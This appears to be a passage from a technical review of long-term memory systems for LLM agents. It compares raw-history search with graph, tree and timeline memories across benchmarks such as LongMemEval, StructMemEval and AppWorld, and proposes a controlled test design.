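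| Text given to the answering model | LongMemEval-S, flat | LongMemEval-S, graph | LongMemEval-M, flat | LongMemEval-M, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sessions behind the results | 76.0 | 89.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 |
| Only the extracted entries | 75.2 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 59.2 |

The graph worked much better for finding the right sessions than for replacing them. When a small Llama model built the memory and answered the questions, the graph's lead with the original sessions was only 0.6 points on LongMemEval-S and 2.2 points on LongMemEval-M.

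This is the strongest result for graphs on a standard memory benchmark, but the winning graph search did not follow any links. It compared the question with the entity descriptions and retrieved the sessions for the matching entities. Adding neighbouring entities made almost no difference. The gain therefore came from the descriptions, which a flat index could also hold.

Second, the final comparison excluded the original text from the flat index. In an earlier test on LongMemEval-M, the graph found 76.6% of the relevant sessions in its first five results. A flat index of extracted entries found 70.6%, and one that also included the original sessions found 76.9%.

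Hu, Wei and colleagues also found that answers on HaluMem, a benchmark with many changing facts, improved when the system could revise stored entries instead of only adding new ones. However, some revisions introduced errors, and the test had no raw-history baseline.

Sun (2026), in *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering*, kept the original LoCoMo messages and added only links between messages that mention the same entity or are adjacent in time. The flat and graph searches used the same vectors and each returned 25 messages. Across 1,986 questions, the graph search raised recall from 79.7% to 84.5%, a clear improvement. The F1 score of the answers rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

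F1 may understate the benefit. When asked how long a couple had been married, the graph version correctly answered "5 years" but scored lower than a long, wrong answer that shared more words with the reference. The answering model was also GPT-3.5, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra evidence.

*Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (Andreev, 2026) varied the number of levels in a memory tree separately from the amount of text. Raising the text budget from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens improved accuracy by 10 to 18 points at every depth. With 4,000 tokens, one level scored 60.7%, two levels 48.3%, three 55.1% and four 52.8%. The test had only 89 questions, and none of the differences between one level and a deeper tree was statistically significant. The results therefore give no evidence that depth improves accuracy and too little evidence to conclude that it reduces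 it.

### Tests that organised memories win

Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* that LoCoMo and LongMemEval rarely require an organised memory. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, uses tasks for which a person would take structured notes: working out family and company trees, keeping track of changing situations, settling shared debts and judging someone's tastes. The main set has 51 long scenarios of at least 250 messages each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each system, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

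| System | Changing situations | Trees | Debts | Tastes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search, 10 results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Mem-agent | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

Mem-agent is a language model that keeps its own notes in linked text files. In one scenario, a user moves away, meets new neighbours and later moves back. A search for "neighbours" returns people from both places, while good notes list them by location. On short scenarios, plain search did better than Mem0 and Mem-agent, but its accuracy fell quickly once the relevant messages no longer all fit in the results.

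This is a failure of top-k retrieval on the same kind of question as "What has changed in my life this year?", but it is weaker evidence against a flat store. Mem-agent had a model process every message, while the baseline retrieved ten messages with one search. Retrieving 20 instead did not help much, but the main comparison doesn't include an agent that searches the raw messages repeatedly. Mem0 also performed worse on average with the graph, so organising memory helped only in some forms.

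Even Mem-agent calculated few of the debts correctly. It sometimes skipped a payment, recorded one twice or invented one, and a single mistake in hundreds of messages usually makes the final sum wrong. When Shutova and colleagues gave the agents hints on how to organise their notes, the scores often rose considerably. This suggests that the models could keep a suitable structure but did not identify the need for one without hints.

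Plain search also performs poorly on tasks with many steps. *FlexA-Mem* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares memories using the same model, encoder and token budget on LongMemEval and on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks through the interfaces of nine apps. FlexA-Mem stores the original text unchanged and shows the model a timeline of short records of past steps, along with relevant original text.

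| Memory, 4,000 tokens | LongMemEval | AppWorld, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 over short pieces of raw history | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| A-Mem | 52.0% | 9.4% |
| A-Mem with a running summary | 50.7% | 26.1% |
| FlexA-Mem | 78.0% | 40.3% |
| Whole history, no budget | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On AppWorld, agents without an overview of their earlier steps kept logging in again and rereading the same documentation, because an agent about to send money has no reason to search for its last login. A timeline of those steps, which is neither a tree nor a graph, solved most of this problem. On 147 tasks the researchers had not used before, agents with only the timeline completed 76.2%, compared with 76.9% for the full system. On another set of tasks, agents completed 61.3% with a timeline written by fixed rules and 67.3% with one written by a language model, a difference that could be due to chance.

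A-Mem scored only 52.0% on LongMemEval because it returned entries of up to about 2,000 tokens, so few fitted into the token budget. Plain vector search over entries of the same size had a similar score, 54.8%. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, A-Mem rose to 88.6% and overtook BM25, which scored 85.9%.

The last row also qualifies the October results, in which a smaller model scored only 22.2% with the history in its prompt. GPT-5.4 mini scored 88.4%, more than any memory with a budget of 4,000 tokens. A strong model may not need to search a history of that length, though it then has to read about 100,000 tokens for every question.

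In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on 40 shopping tasks, each with six dependent steps. The share of steps completed rose from 23.8% without memory to 31.6% with Mem0 and 31.1% with Hindsight, another memory system, but hardly any tasks were completed in full. The baseline could not see earlier steps, so the study shows that having some memory helps, but not whether raw history would have helped as much.

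### Whether the benchmarks ask the right questions

Supporters of organised memory can argue that raw history wins because most benchmark questions ask for a stated fact, and the results above partly support this. Plain search did well on LongMemEval but failed on StructMemEval and AppWorld. T-Mem's triggers made almost no difference on LoCoMo but a large one on LoCoMo-Plus, where relevance is only implied. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that models with almost perfect scores on LoCoMo score only 40% to 60% on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another.

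But organised memories don't always do better on harder questions. On InMind, which also tests implied relevance, six elaborate systems did no better than plain search. On BEAM-100K, raw history scored highest on summarisation and on questions about several sessions.

The benchmarks have other weaknesses that affect scores for both flat and organised memories. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that some LoCoMo questions test reasoning more than memory, such as whether a character would likely own Dr. Seuss books. It also cites an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's labels are wrong, or about 100 of the 1,540 questions. That many errors would make a lead of one or two points hard to interpret.

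Scoring against a reference answer also misses part of what a memory is for. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, had a model judge whether responses respected constraints from earlier conversations. Responses did better on this measure when memories clarified what the user meant, and worse when memories were irrelevant. For example, a recipe with peanuts could be on topic and factually correct but fail such a check if the user had earlier mentioned a peanut allergy.

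None of these comparisons measured whether people could understand why a memory was retrieved, so raw history's good scores are not evidence against Helmi's third complaint, opacity.

### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would build four stores from the same conversations and change one thing at a time:

| Store | What a better score than the row above would show |
|---|---|
| Original messages in a flat index | – |
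| The same messages plus facts and summaries by a language model, still flat | Rewriting helps |
| The same entries with random links between them | Extra search steps help |
| The same entries with the system's own links | The organisation itself helps |

All four would need the same encoder, reranker, answering model, prompt, number of retrieved tokens and total computation. If building a graph takes two million tokens, the flat store should be able to use as many when questions arrive, for example by having a model score every message, as Jetriever does. Oracle retrieval for each store would show whether a failure came from building the memory or from searching it.

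The questions should cover stated facts, broader kinds, implied relevance and patterns over many messages, with a separate score for each. The test would need far more questions than current benchmarks have. If exactly one of the two memories is right on a fifth of the questions, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, takes about 620 questions of each type. BEAM-100K has 40 of each. Questions about the same conversation are not independent, so the number needed would be higher than 620.

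Opacity needs a separate test, in which researchers would give people failed searches, along with the record each system keeps, and ask them to find the cause. The researchers would plant the faults, such as a missing fact, a wrong link or an outdated entry, so that they could count the correct diagnoses. They would also measure how long each diagnosis took.
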